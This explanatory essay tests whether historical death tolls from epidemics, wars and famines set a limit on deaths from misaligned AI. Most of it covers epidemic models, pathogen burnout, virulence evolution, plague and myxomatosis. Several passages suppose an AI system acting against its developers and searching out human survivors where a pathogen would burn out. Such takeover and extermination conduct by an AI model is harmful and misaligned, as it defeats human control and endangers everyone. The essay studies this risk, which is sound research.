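# Why epidemics stop short of killing everyone, and whether a goal-directed AI would

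## The argument from historical death tolls, and the objection to it

Epidemics, wars and famines have killed tens of millions of people at a time, but none on record has killed most of the people alive when it began. The largest was probably the Black Death, the plague pandemic of 1346 to 1353, which by a high estimate killed just over a quarter of the world's population. Some researchers fear that future AI systems, acting against their developers' intentions, could kill most or all of humanity. People who forecast that risk often start with the historical record, and some treat its worst events as a rough limit on what AI could do.

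The quantity they compare is the death fraction, meaning the share of a stated population that an event kills. It matters which population. The Black Death killed perhaps half of Europe and a much smaller share of the world. The historical maximum is the largest death fraction on record for a given kind of event and a given population, and the inference from that maximum to AI is the cap argument:

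1. No recorded epidemic, war or famine has killed more than about 27% of the world's people.
2. A catastrophe caused by AI would belong to the same class of events.
3. Therefore AI is unlikely to kill a larger share of the world's people than that.

Some forecasters do argue from historical death tolls, though few people state the argument so plainly. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters (people with strong records on short-range political and economic questions) and 89 experts estimated the risk of various global disasters. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, quotes one team as saying that some of its members thought the logistics of killing even a tenth of humanity made it a very low probability event "based on the base rate". They applied the same reasoning to near-extinction. The median superforecaster put the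 chance of AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year span by 2100 at 2.13%, and the chance of AI leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive at 0.38%. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. The historical record was only one influence on these estimates, since many forecasters also doubted that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time. The forecasts closed in October 2022, so they don't reflect later AI progress.

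### The objection

Premise 2 is the weak point. A reference class is the set of past observations from which a forecaster estimates a probability. For example, a car insurer might use the accidents of other drivers in the same city. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that such an estimate is only as good as the similarity between the process behind the new event and the one behind the past events. A plague and an AI system with a goal could both kill a great many people and still have little similarity in how the killing proceeds or why it stops.

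Epidemics limit themselves because a pathogen that kills its hosts or leaves them immune runs short of people to infect. An agent with a goal can search for the remaining targets, which a pathogen does not do, and can change its methods as targets become scarce. The largest recorded disease tolls may therefore show where epidemics tend to run down, which need not have any bearing on where such an agent would stop.

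One of the tournament teams came close to this point while arguing for a low forecast. Hadshar quotes its members as saying that tracking down nearly everyone would take so many resources that an AI "would have to be explicitly focused on causing human extinction". This may well be a good reason for a low forecast, but the record of epidemics stops being a guide if an AI does have that focus.

The objection concerns disease, but much of the record consists of wars and famines, which end for reasons other than a shortage of hosts. The Second World War, for example, killed about 3% of the world's people and ended when the Axis powers were defeated. An agent that need not stop might also stop anyway, since a system able to hunt survivors may have no reason to do so. The objection removes one reason for confidence that the toll would be low, but a forecaster who wants to predict a high toll needs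 further evidence about what AI systems would want and be able to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that AI extinction has any usable reference class, although they grant that this is a matter of degree. If they are right, premise 2 fails, but so do the alternative reference classes that more worried forecasters prefer, such as extinctions of animal species. They object to using extinction forecasts to justify public policy, which requires a high standard of proof. For someone who only needs a starting point for a forecast, a poor reference class with its faults written down still seems better than none.

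### What the record contains

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* (2023), the Berkeley AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt built a dataset from Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters. He divided each death toll by the world population when the event began. He left out genocides because they often took place during wars whose tolls already included the victims. This left 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Of these, 17 lasted less than a decade and killed at least 1%. The table in his draft, *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, lists them as eight famines, five epidemics and four wars, though the draft's text gives four epidemics and five wars.

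Eleven of the 17 began after 1500, which works out at about 0.02 a year, or two a century. Steinhardt starts the count at 1500 because older events are probably underreported. For larger events he fits a curve. Among catastrophes above the 1% line, frequency falls roughly in proportion to size, so that the yearly rate of events with a world death fraction of at least *r* is about

0.02 × (1% / *r*).

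At *r* = 10%, this is 0.002 a year, or once every 500 years, which gives a chance of about 5% over 25 years.

The figure for a 10% toll is less reliable than the figure for 1%. None of the eleven events since 1500 killed more than 3.1% of the world's people. Only two events in the table exceed 10%, the Black Death at 27.2% and the sixth-century Plague of Justinian at 14.9%, and both death tolls are uncertain. Two events in roughly two thousand years would be a rate of 0.001 a year, half the fitted rate, but two events are too few for the difference to mean much.

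Steinhardt treats the historical death tolls as a starting point, not a cap. *Forecasting AI (Overview)* (2023) describes reference classes as a strong baseline from which expert forecasters start. He begins with the 5% chance of a 10% toll over 25 years and expects AI to add another 10 percentage points. He argues that AI belongs in the same class as the causes of past catastrophes because AI systems can copy themselves and adapt quickly, as novel organisms do, and may coordinate and seek power, as armies and states do. Being a technology is not enough to put AI in that class, he argues, since many technologies have appeared and none has yet caused a catastrophe by his definition.

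He also considers the extinction of other species, and his conclusion is much like the objection. Pathogens and predators seldom wipe out the species they live on, because their own numbers collapse when their victims become rare. He concludes that a species that does destroy another is usually one that the victim has had no chance to adapt to and that doesn't need the victim to reproduce. An AI system that could run its own power stations and factories would fit that description. So he provides both the base rates and a reason to think that the worst human catastrophes are an incomplete guide to the risk from AI.

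The largest tolls look quite different depending on whether one divides by the world or by the region:

| Event | Estimated deaths | Share of the world | Share of a region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1346–1353 | 50 million (Europe only) to 122 million | 11% to 27% | 50–60% of Europe, disputed |
| Americas after 1492, to 1600 | 48 million | about 9.5%, over a century | about 90% of Native Americans |
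| Influenza, 1918–1920 | 17.4 million to 100 million | 1% to 5.4% | reportedly 25% in Samoa, 90% in some Alaskan populations |
| Second World War, 1939–1945 | 70 million | 3.1% | varied greatly between countries |

The 27% in premise 1 is less certain than it looks. Steinhardt divides 122 million deaths by a world population of 450 million. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) puts the toll in Europe at about 50 million and gives no figure for the world because no comprehensive estimate exists. Fifty million is 11% of 450 million, and the true share is higher because plague also killed many people in western Asia and North Africa.

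Even the European figure is disputed. Izdebski, Guzowski and colleagues (2022) tested it with pollen in *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe*. Medieval farming depended on rural labour, so a region that lost half its people should have grown much less grain, and scrub and forest should have spread over the abandoned fields. The team compared pollen from 261 lakes and wetlands in 19 present-day countries for the century before the plague and the century after it. They found abandoned fields and returning forest in central Italy, but farming expanded in Poland. They conclude that mortality was devastating in some regions and negligible in others, and that the usual average of around 50% comes from extending figures for a few well-documented areas to the whole continent. Pollen is an indirect measure of deaths, but it covers places with hardly any written records.

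The range of death tolls given for the 1918 influenza comes from differing global estimates, which Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) compares. The most recent of them is 17.4 million deaths. A widely cited older estimate is 50 million, though the researchers who made it thought the real number might be twice as high.

The Americas are the difficult case for the claim that death tolls have a cap. Our World in Data puts their population at about 54 million before Columbus and 5.6 million in 1600. This was a net loss over a century, and war, conquest and slavery contributed to it along with a series of diseases, so it is not the toll of one epidemic. Because of his ten-year limit, Steinhardt counts only parts of it, chiefly the Mexican epidemics of 1520 (1.3% of the world population) and 1545–1548 (1.7%). The whole loss is about 9.5% of the world population in 1519, which he puts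 at 506 million. That share is low mainly because the Americas held only about a tenth of the world's people, and their own population fell by about 90%.

Steinhardt also mentions, outside his dataset, a prehistoric 97% drop in the human population, which some have linked to the eruption of the Toba supervolcano. If this happened, premise 1 would be false for natural disasters. But the figure is part of a contested hypothesis, so neither side should rely heavily on it.

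### Ceiling, base rate and tail

The conclusion follows from premises 1 and 2 only with an added assumption about how the largest past event bears on future ones. People who make the cap argument tend to shift between three such assumptions.

The boldest claim is that the historical maximum is a hard ceiling, which events of this kind cannot exceed, or not by much. A list of past events cannot establish this, because every maximum on the list was once a new record. On Steinhardt's figures, a forecaster in 1340 who took the Plague of Justinian as the ceiling would have expected a death toll of at most 14.9%, and would have seen nearly double that within fifteen years. Defending a ceiling requires a mechanism that stops the killing. For epidemics, self-limitation could be that mechanism, but it would not constrain an agent in directed pursuit, so the objection weakens this claim the most.

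A low base rate is a more modest claim. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs within a reference class, so saying that 10% tolls have occurred about once in five centuries means that they are rare, not that larger ones are impossible. This claim survives the objection fairly well, because a forecaster can accept that AI differs from plague and still start from the low rate and adjust upward, as Steinhardt does. The disagreement is then about how far to adjust.

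Another argument is that death tolls have a thin tail, meaning that their frequency drops so steeply with size that tolls near 100% are practically impossible, even though nothing forbids them. Vasco Grilo makes this argument about wars in *Can a war cause human extinction?* He took yearly combatant deaths from 1816 to 2014 as a share of the world population, fitted 111 types of statistical distribution to the worst tenth of the years, and used each fit to estimate the chance of a year in which war kills everyone. His preferred estimate, the median of the hundred best fits, is about 6 in 100 trillion per year. He adds that assigning "an AI, bio or nuclear war" a decent chance of causing extinction would require extraordinary evidence.

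That number depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. With a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size cuts the frequency by the same factor, Grilo gets 0.0122% a year, roughly two billion times as much. About a hundred of his curves account for at least 99.7% of the variation in the data, yet the yearly extinction risks they imply range from zero to 15.7%. Such a wide range is to be expected, because combatant deaths in the worst year in the data were 0.15% of the world's people, and the curves have to be extended to 100%. Aaron Clauset, who has published on the statistics of war, told Grilo that such calculations "are fun, but they are not science". Grilo says his estimates could easily be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

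Grilo later tried a similar approach on epidemics since 1500. In *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* he finds that the frequency of bad years does not fall off fast enough to make extinction astronomically unlikely, which is surprising if one expects self-limitation to produce a thin tail. His estimate of the risk depends on how many of the worst years he includes. It is as high as 0.08% a year, but as low as 1 in 10^34 if he uses only the two worst, which he rightly considers too few. The thick tail comes largely from the Americas in the sixteenth century, and from his assumption that the records from that time miss more than nine deaths in ten. Grilo does not believe this result as a forecast either. He guesses that the yearly chance of a natural pandemic causing extinction is below 1 in 10 billion, and agrees with a commenter that no large population today is cut off from the world's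 diseases as the Americas were.

The same author's figures therefore show a thin tail for wars, which people direct, and a thick one for epidemics, which limit themselves. The shape of the tail evidently depends on more than whether the killing limits itself, and it can be used to predict future deaths only if the process that produced the data stays the same. Clauset also questioned whether wars over such long periods can be treated as draws from a single unchanging distribution. An AI system that pursued people would be a new process, so the curve from past data would not describe it.

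## How epidemic models explain why deaths slow

Epidemiologists have had a mathematical account of how epidemics limit themselves since 1927, when William Kermack and Anderson McKendrick published theirs. It supports the cap argument less than one might expect, because a shortage of susceptible people explains why an epidemic ends but usually isn't the main reason people survive one.

### The basic model

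Brauer (2017), in *Mathematical epidemiology*, sets out the simplest version. It divides a closed population of *N* people into three compartments: *S* people are susceptible, *I* are infectious, and *R* are "removed", meaning that they have recovered with immunity or died. Let β be the number of people one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible, and γ the fraction of infectious people who recover or die each day. The daily changes are then

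*S*′ = −β*I* × *S*/*N*

*I*′ = β*I* × *S*/*N* − γ*I*

*R*′ = γ*I*

The equation includes the factor *S*/*N* because contacts with people who are no longer susceptible produce no new cases. An infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The basic reproduction number R0 is the average number of people one case infects when everyone is susceptible, so it equals β/γ. For example, if a case would infect 0.4 people a day and stays infectious for five days, R0 is 2.

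As the epidemic proceeds, each case infects only R0 × *S*/*N* others, where *S*/*N* is the share of the population still susceptible. Once that share falls below 1/R0, each case infects fewer than one other person and the number of infectious people starts to drop. The threshold is half the population for an R0 of 2 and a fifth for an R0 of 5.

The turning point is not the end, because a great many people are infectious at the peak and they go on infecting others. To find the final size *z*, the share of the population that has caught the disease by the end, it helps to follow one person, as *Optimal but unequitable prophylactic distribution of vaccine* does. If infection strikes at random, that person's chance of escaping it is exp(−Λ), where Λ is their total exposure over the whole epidemic. Each case exposes R0 people on average, and the cases amount to a share *z* of the population, so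 the average person's exposure is R0 × *z*. The chance of escaping must also equal the share who do escape, 1 − *z*. Therefore

*z* = 1 − exp(−R0 × *z*)

This equation has no simple solution, but we can solve it numerically. At an R0 of 2, 80% of people catch the disease. At 3, 94% do, and at 5, 99.3% do. If R0 is 1 or less, the only solution is zero, so there is no epidemic.

So the model leaves some people uninfected, and Brauer notes that simple models with control measures do too. The uninfected share can be very small, although 0.7% of eight billion people is still about 56 million. The equation assumes that everyone mixes at random and that nobody changes their behaviour. Real epidemics are often smaller than it predicts. *Beyond R0* works through one reason, which is that some people infect many others while most infect few or none. The greater this variation, the smaller the outbreak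 tends to be for a given R0.

### Catching the disease and dying of it

The death fraction is the product of two numbers:

death fraction = share infected × share of the infected who die

The final-size equation gives only the share of the population that gets infected. The share of infected people who die depends on what the pathogen does inside the body, and it varies far more between diseases than the share infected does.

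Melo and Santos (2026), in *Final size of a structured SIRD Model with active-population force of infection*, collect published estimates of R0 and the share of infected people who die for several diseases. Early studies of COVID-19 in Wuhan put R0 between 1.4 and 3.9 and the share who die between 0.39% and 1.33%. Without control measures, the final-size equation predicts that between 51% and 98% of the population would be infected and between 0.2% and 1.3% would die. Even at the top of that range, where almost everyone is infected, deaths stay near 1% of the population because about 99 in 100 infected people survive.

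Ebola in Guinea in 2014 had an R0 between 1.44 and 2.01 and killed between 67% and 74% of known cases. By the same arithmetic, it would kill 36% to 59% of a population that did nothing to protect itself. The real outbreak killed a far smaller share because people isolated patients and buried the dead more safely, measures the basic model leaves out. But in that model, a disease that spreads moderately well and kills most of those it infects could kill more than 27% of the population, the high estimate for the share of the world killed by the Black Death, before it ran short of hosts.

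Some of the deadliest known viruses barely spread between people. Melo and Santos cite estimates that Nipah virus in Bangladesh kills 40–75% of cases and that H5N1 bird flu kills 50–60%. But a person with Nipah infects only about 0.33 other people on average, and a person with H5N1 infects 0.1 to 0.25. Most people who catch either virus get it from animals, and the chains of human infection that follow are short.

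Contagious diseases stop short of killing everyone mostly because infected people recover. Suppose a disease has an R0 of 5 and kills half of those it infects. About 49.7% of the population dies, 49.7% recovers and 0.7% never catches it, so nearly 99% of the survivors have had the disease. At an R0 of 2, recovered people still outnumber those who escaped infection unless the disease kills more than about three-quarters of those it infects. This matters for the comparison with AI because a recovered person is usually immune to the pathogen, whereas someone who survives an attack by an agent pursuing them is still a target.

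### When nobody recovers

A hypothetical disease with an R0 of 2 that kills everyone it infects in a closed population shows what a shortage of hosts can do by itself. The outcome depends on how people's contacts change as the population shrinks.

Under density-dependent transmission, contacts per host fall as the population thins. If half the people in a district die, each survivor meets half as many people as before. The final-size equation still holds, however many of the infected die, because a contact prevented by a death and a contact with an immune person both lead to no new infection. So if the disease kills everyone it infects, 80% of the population dies and about 20% never catches it.

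Under frequency-dependent transmission, contacts per host stay the same however few hosts remain. Diekmann, de Koeijer and Metz (1996), in *On the Final Size of Epidemics within Herds*, worked out the final size for this pattern. They had in mind a distemper virus among seals. Seals resting on a sandbank lie about the same distance apart in a small colony as in a large one, so a seal whose colony has shrunk still has as many neighbours. Let *s* be the share that escapes infection, *n* the share alive at the end, and *f* the chance that an infected animal survives. Then

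*s* = *n*^(R0/(1 − *f*))

*n* − *s* = *f* × (1 − *s*)

In the second equation, the survivors are the people who escaped infection plus those who caught it and recovered. If nobody recovers, *f* is zero, so *n* equals *s*. With an R0 of 2, the first equation becomes *s* = *s*², which only 0 and 1 satisfy. The solution *s* = 1 means no epidemic took place. Once an epidemic is under way, *s* = 0 and no one survives.

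This may seem to contradict the earlier point that an epidemic declines once each case infects fewer than one other. It does decline, but it still reaches everyone. The relation *s* = *n*² holds at every moment of the epidemic as well as at the end, which gives the following course:

| Share of the population still alive | Share that has escaped infection so far | Share of the living who carry the infection |
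|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 1% | 90% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 99% |

The number of infected people peaks when half the population is alive and then falls. But the number of healthy people falls even faster, so a growing share of each healthy person's contacts are infected, and that person's risk rises even as the epidemic shrinks. Under density-dependent transmission, that risk eventually falls with the number of cases, which spares the last 20%.

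A fall in deaths per day doesn't show that anyone will survive, because deaths per day must eventually fall in any process that runs out of victims. Survival depends on the risk to each remaining person as people become scarce, whether the threat is an epidemic or an agent that searches for survivors.

Complete extermination in this model requires that no one recovers. For an R0 of 2, the results for less deadly diseases are:

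| Share of the infected who die | Escape infection, density-dependent | Escape infection, frequency-dependent | Death fraction, density-dependent | Death fraction, frequency-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 9% | 40% | 46% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7% | 72% | 89% |
| 100% | 20% | 0% | 80% | 100% |

Recovered people protect others by taking up contacts that might otherwise have been with someone susceptible, but dead people don't if the living replace them with new contacts. Melo and Santos prove a more general result for two groups with different rates of transmission, recovery and death, where contacts depend on the number of people still alive. As long as some of the infected recover, some people in each group escape infection, whatever the transmission rate. That number may be tiny, as the 90% row shows.

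The choice between the two patterns affects the death toll most for a very deadly disease that can barely spread. At an R0 of 1.5, a disease that kills every case spares 42% of people under density dependence and nobody under frequency dependence. At an R0 of 5, it spares 0.7% under density dependence and still nobody under frequency dependence. Diekmann and colleagues call the difference at high R0 negligible. That is fair for estimating a death toll, but not for assessing extinction, because some people survive in one case and none in the other.

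The result depends on two questionable assumptions. Diekmann and colleagues assume that a host's risk of dying at any moment is proportional to how infectious it is, which is reasonable if the same replication of the virus causes both, and they left the general case unsolved. The model is also deterministic and treats the population as a continuous quantity, so a hundredth of a person can catch the disease. This matters little at an R0 of 2. Starting from eight billion people, the formula predicts that the number of uninfected people falls to one when about 89,000 people are still alive. Nearly all of them are infected, so luck would probably not save the last uninfected person.

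The assumption of constant contacts is much harder to accept. Those 89,000 people would have to keep meeting one another at random, at the old rate, while they were dying and scattered over every continent. A herd of seals can move closer together on its sandbank, but the last people in Iceland and New Zealand couldn't gather like that.

### Which pattern fits human populations

At ordinary population sizes, the evidence leans towards frequency dependence. According to *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling*, antibody surveys for a range of directly transmitted human diseases are roughly consistent with an R0 that does not change with population size. This makes some sense, since villagers have family, friends and workmates much as city dwellers do.

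Experiments on other species are less clear. When researchers varied the density of ladybirds, infections with a sexually transmitted mite rose with density, because crowded ladybirds mated with more partners. Such a mite would be expected to spread in a frequency-dependent way, since animals seek out mates even when mates are rare. *Do fatal infectious diseases eradicate host species?* (2018) compares several mathematical forms of transmission with laboratory infections of salamander larvae. Some forms that allow the host to die out fit the data as well as others that rule it out.

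A population can also follow more than one pattern of transmission. *Host-parasite population dynamics under combined frequency- and density-dependent transmission* (Ryder, Miller and colleagues, 2007) modelled hosts with two kinds of contact, such as social contacts that depend on density and sexual contacts that don't. When most transmission depended on density, adding even a small amount that didn't made it possible for the host to go extinct. People who nurse their relatives or live with a partner have contacts that don't depend on density, and would probably keep them long after markets and schools had emptied.

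But a comparison of villages with cities is little evidence about a world that has lost 99% of its people, because villages still have neighbours, roads and trade. Extending the frequency-dependent pattern to the last few thousand survivors means extrapolating far beyond the data, as Grilo's curves for war deaths do. Contacts seem more likely to hold up fairly well through the early losses and then collapse as the survivors become isolated. In that case the frequency-dependent model would give a good idea of how bad an epidemic could get but would not reliably predict whether anyone would survive.

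### The pathogen usually dies out first

A pathogen needs an unbroken chain of infections, and the chain can break long before the hosts are gone. In a standard model, an introduction by a single case fails to take off with probability 1/R0, so half of these introductions fail when R0 is 2. A pathogen that does take off can still die out after the main wave, when few people are infectious and few are susceptible. Earn and McCluskey (2025) point out that the basic model produces at most one outbreak without new susceptible people. The pathogen can persist only if births or fading immunity supply them.

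Burnout happens when a pathogen dies out after a major epidemic has used up most susceptible hosts. In *The probability of epidemic burnout in the stochastic SIR model*, Parsons, Bolker and colleagues (2024) added births, ordinary deaths and chance to the basic model. They derived a formula for the probability of burnout and checked it against simulations that follow individuals. Burnout is almost certain for a typical short infection that leaves people immune, in a well-mixed human population of realistic size. Longer infectious periods make it less likely.

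A disease is least likely to persist at an R0 of about 2.57 if its infections are very short, or about 2 if they last longer. Persistence becomes more likely as R0 moves away from these values in either direction. This is roughly because cases cannot start to rise again until the susceptible share of the population has climbed back to 1/R0. With an R0 of 2, that share has to climb 30 percentage points, from 20% to 50%. With an R0 of 1.5 it has to climb 25 points, from 42% to 67%, and with an R0 of 5 only 19 points, from just under 1% to 20%. If births each year equal 2% of the population, a 30-point climb takes well over a decade, and the disease has to survive that whole time through an unbroken chain of infections that each last a week or two.

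Many infections of this type have nonetheless persisted among people for centuries. Parsons and colleagues conclude that births alone cannot explain this, so something outside the well-mixed model must be keeping these diseases going. Fading immunity is one possibility. A related analysis, *The probability that an emerging infectious disease will burn out* (2024), includes it and finds that the virus behind COVID-19 was almost certain to persist once it had taken off. A persistent pathogen can return in later waves, as plague did in Europe, so the death toll of a single epidemic may understate how many people a disease eventually kills.

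*Mechanisms of disease-induced extinction* (de Castro and Bolker, 2005) explains that, in the simplest models of a parasite that lives on a single host species, the parasite always goes extinct before its host if transmission is density-dependent, meaning that contacts are proportional to population density. As deaths reduce the population, each case infects fewer people, and the disease can no longer spread once that number falls below one on average. A disease with an R0 of 2 at full density therefore cannot spread once the population has fallen below half, even if everyone left is susceptible.

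Their review also covers how real diseases can still threaten species. The factors cited most often in field studies are a small population before the epidemic and a reservoir, which is another host species or an environment that keeps the pathogen going when the host in question is rare.

A small population can lose its last members by chance. It may also suffer from an Allee effect, in which a population below a certain density declines on its own, for instance because animals can't find mates. A disease can then cause extinction by pushing the population below that density, without killing every individual. These effects hardly apply to eight billion people, but they could apply to an isolated community or to the few thousand survivors of a far larger catastrophe.

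Reservoirs are a more serious exception for humans. A tolerant host species keeps producing the pathogen while the susceptible one declines, so the risk to each remaining individual need not fall. Maslov and Sneppen (2017), in *Severe population collapses and species extinctions in multihost epidemic dynamics*, note that more than half of known human pathogens also infect other species. Some pathogens need no second host because they can multiply in the environment. Sun, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Infection-induced host extinction*, modelled this kind of pathogen with the fungus that has devastated amphibians in mind. In their model, the fungus can eliminate its host even though transmission depends on density, provided that it sustains itself outside the animals and does enough damage to their survival and breeding.

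Exceptions like these seem to account for the actual extinctions. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, an article about a contagious cancer in Tasmanian devils, reports that its authors knew of no single-host pathogen that had driven its host entirely to extinction. They still worried about the devils, because devils spread the cancer by biting, often while mating, and may keep doing so when they are rare.

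### Whether the pathogen becomes milder

Epidemics could also limit themselves through attenuation, in which a pathogen evolves to cause milder disease. Biologists once expected this of all pathogens because they thought harming the host was a poor long-term strategy. *Theory and Empiricism in Virulence Evolution* traces how they came to doubt this in the mid-twentieth century, when they began to consider competition between strains. A strain that spreads better will displace a milder one, regardless of the effect on the host population.

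The theory that replaced the old view rests on a trade-off. Cressler, McLeod and colleagues (2015), in *The adaptive evolution of virulence*, start from a version of R0 that separates the ways an infection can end:

R0 = β*S* / (μ + ν + γ)

Here *S* is the density of susceptible hosts, β is the transmission rate for a given density, μ is the ordinary death rate, γ is now the recovery rate alone, and ν is the extra death rate due to infection, which theorists call virulence. Dividing by the sum of the three rates is the same as multiplying by the average length of an infection. If nothing else changed, a lower ν would lengthen infections and raise R0, so pathogens would become harmless. The trade-off hypothesis is that multiplying faster in the body makes a pathogen both more infectious and more deadly, so a pathogen can't lower ν without lowering β too.

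How virulent a pathogen evolves to be depends on the shape of the trade-off. *The three Ts of virulence evolution during zoonotic emergence* explains that if transmission rises in a straight line with virulence, selection favours the greatest possible virulence. If the gains in transmission level off, selection favours an intermediate level, because beyond some point the pathogen loses more transmission from its hosts dying early than it gains from being more infectious.

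In the simplest form of the theory, a shortage of hosts doesn't favor milder strains, because the host density *S* multiplies every strain's R0 equally. Suppose a severe strain has an R0 of 3 and a mild one an R0 of 2. If host density halves, the values fall to 1.5 and 1. The severe strain still has the higher R0, and if density falls further, the mild one dies out first. In this model the strain with the highest R0 displaces the others in the long run, and reducing host density doesn't change which strain that is.

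During an epidemic, the strain that is growing fastest gains ground even if its R0 is lower. Imagine a severe strain that infects three people a week when everyone is susceptible and lasts one week, and a mild strain that infects two people a week and lasts two weeks. The mild strain has the higher R0, 4 against 3. At first the severe strain grows faster, adding 2 cases per existing case each week (3 new infections minus 1 that ends), against 1.5 for the mild strain (2 minus 0.5). When only 30% of people are still susceptible, the severe strain shrinks by 0.1 per case each week and the mild one grows by 0.1.

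Cressler and colleagues report that theorists broadly agree that strains are more virulent early in an epidemic and milder as the disease settles down. An experiment with two strains of a virus that infects bacteria found the same pattern. One strain mostly killed its hosts and spread to new ones, while the other mostly stayed in the host's genome and passed to its descendants. The deadly strain dominated early and the mild one later, as a model had predicted. Testing this in animals or people is much harder because the hosts evolve too, as rabbits did in response to the myxoma virus, and because medical treatment changes.

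So virulence may fall from its early peak, but only towards the level that gives the highest R0, which may still be deadly. The decline also takes time, and a pathogen that dies out after one wave may kill most of its victims before milder strains replace the severe ones.

Attenuation beyond this needs other conditions, of which restricted movement is the best supported. In a fragmented population, a highly virulent strain quickly infects everyone nearby and runs out of new hosts, while a milder strain still has susceptible neighbours. Several experiments with bacteria and their viruses have produced milder strains in this way. A society that broke up into isolated settlements might favour mild strains for the same reason. However, differences between the settlements could work against this. *Metapopulation heterogeneities in host mobility, productivity, and immunocompetency always increase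 virulence* finds that such differences among linked populations raise virulence.

Other features of a catastrophe would favour deadlier strains. If hosts are likely to die soon of something else, a pathogen gains little by being mild, so the theory generally predicts that higher mortality from other causes selects for more virulence. Several laboratory experiments support this, though one in which researchers kept replacing 80% of the hosts found the opposite. Most models also predict more virulence in pathogens that survive well outside the body, because they depend less on a living host to spread. Smallpox and tuberculosis, which both persist for a long time in the environment, fit this prediction.

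The trade-off has only moderate support. *The three Ts* lists evidence from malaria, HIV and several animal diseases, but Cressler and colleagues say direct demonstrations are surprisingly uncommon and few experiments measure the quantities in the equations.

Even when attenuation occurs, it may not protect the host population. Boldin and Kisdi (2016), in *Evolutionary suicide through a non-catastrophic bifurcation*, show that under frequency-dependent transmission, either rising or falling virulence can lead a pathogen to drive its host, and therefore itself, to extinction. When infected hosts live longer, more of the population is infected at any one time. If infection also reduces fertility, births can then drop below deaths, so a milder disease can wipe out a population that had survived a deadlier one.

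## What epidemics in people and animals have done

In past outbreaks, pathogens have become milder, survivors have become immune and hosts have become scarce, but each of these changes has limited deaths only under certain conditions. Pathogens have usually become milder only after most of the damage was done.

### How quickly plague and myxomatosis became milder

Plague grew somewhat milder during each of its first two pandemics, which began in the sixth century and with the Black Death. The evidence comes from a gene called *pla*, whose product breaks down blood clots and so helps the plague bacterium spread from a flea bite to the lymph nodes. The gene sits on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA outside the chromosome, and each bacterium normally carries many copies.

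*Yersinia pestis strains from Latvia show depletion of the pla virulence gene* (Susat, Bonczarowska and colleagues, 2020) describes plague DNA from two people buried in Riga, probably in the seventeenth century. Plasmids without the *pla* gene outnumbered plasmids with it by about ten to one. The team also examined 28 published genomes from the second pandemic, 18 of which were complete enough to judge. The four strains with the normal number of *pla* copies all came from the Black Death, and the 14 with fewer copies were all later.

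*Attenuation of virulence in Yersinia pestis across three plague pandemics* (Sidhu, Mas Fiol and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this loss in mice, using living strains from Vietnam with the same depletion. In mice with bubonic plague, the form that attacks the lymph nodes, mortality fell from 100% to 85%, and death took about two days longer. In mice with pneumonic or septicaemic plague, the forms that attack the lungs and the blood, the depleted strain was as deadly as the normal one. The same depletion appears in ancient genomes from about a century into each pandemic.

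The explanation is less certain than the measurements. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that plague killed so many rats that the survivors lived in small, scattered colonies. An infected rat that took two days longer to die would have had more time to reach another colony, so milder strains could persist where deadlier ones ran out of hosts. This fits the theory that fragmented populations favour milder strains. But the experiments measured how long infected mice lived, and the rat die-off is itself an assumption. *Plague* (Frickmann, Wiemer and Schmidt-Chanasit, 2026) already describes the gene loss as an adaptation to sparser and less connected rodent populations, but the mouse experiments can't establish this.

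The drop in virulence came too late to limit the Black Death, which was over in seven years. It may have raised the total death toll, because a strain that still kills most of its victims can kill more people if it circulates for longer. Institut Pasteur's *The plague bacillus became less virulent* argues that the gene loss prolonged both pandemics. It also suggests that reduced virulence probably ended them, but the milder strains had appeared hundreds of years earlier. Better hygiene, quarantine and the replacement of black rats by brown ones may also have helped end plague in Europe. Most strains circulating today are still highly virulent. Scientific American's *Black Death Plague That Killed Millions Became Less Fatal* reports that Sidhu is hesitant to extend the finding to other pandemic pathogens.

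Myxoma virus became milder much sooner. It does little harm to the South American rabbits it comes from, but in European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which is usually fatal. Australia released the virus in 1950 to control its wild rabbits. Over the following decades the virologist Frank Fenner and others collected virus from the field and tested it on laboratory rabbits. These rabbits had no history of exposure, so a fall in their death rate had to come from a change in the virus. Kerr, Ghedin and colleagues (2012), in *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents*, give these figures:

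| Period | Share of infected laboratory rabbits that died |
|---|---|
| At release in 1950 | 99.8% |
| Dominant strains within two years | 90–99% |
| Most strains over the next 30 years | 70–95% |

The original strain killed a rabbit in 10 to 12 days. Rabbits with a slightly milder strain lived longer with virus-laden sores, so more mosquitoes picked up the virus from them. Very mild strains spread poorly because the rabbits' immune systems soon controlled them. The virus therefore settled at an intermediate level of virulence, as the trade-off hypothesis predicts, but still killed most of the rabbits it infected. Much the same happened in Europe after a French landowner infected two wild rabbits with a different strain in 1952.

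The rabbits also became more resistant. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) collects 37 trials in which researchers infected wild-caught Australian rabbits. In 1961 the original strain killed 71% of the rabbits from one district, whereas eleven years earlier it would have killed nearly all of them. Resistance rose quickly for about ten years, levelled off for another ten to fifteen, and rose again after Australia introduced European rabbit fleas, which also carry the virus. The rabbit population partly recovered as resistance grew, fell again once the fleas had spread, and then began a second recovery.

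Myxomatosis is the textbook case of a disease growing milder, and it did so quickly at first. But the virus still killed tens of millions of rabbits, and perhaps hundreds of millions, in its first few months. It cut their numbers by more than 90%. Rabbits also breed so fast that natural selection had many generations in which to act within ten years. The same number of human generations would take centuries, so people could not expect inherited resistance to save them from a fast epidemic.

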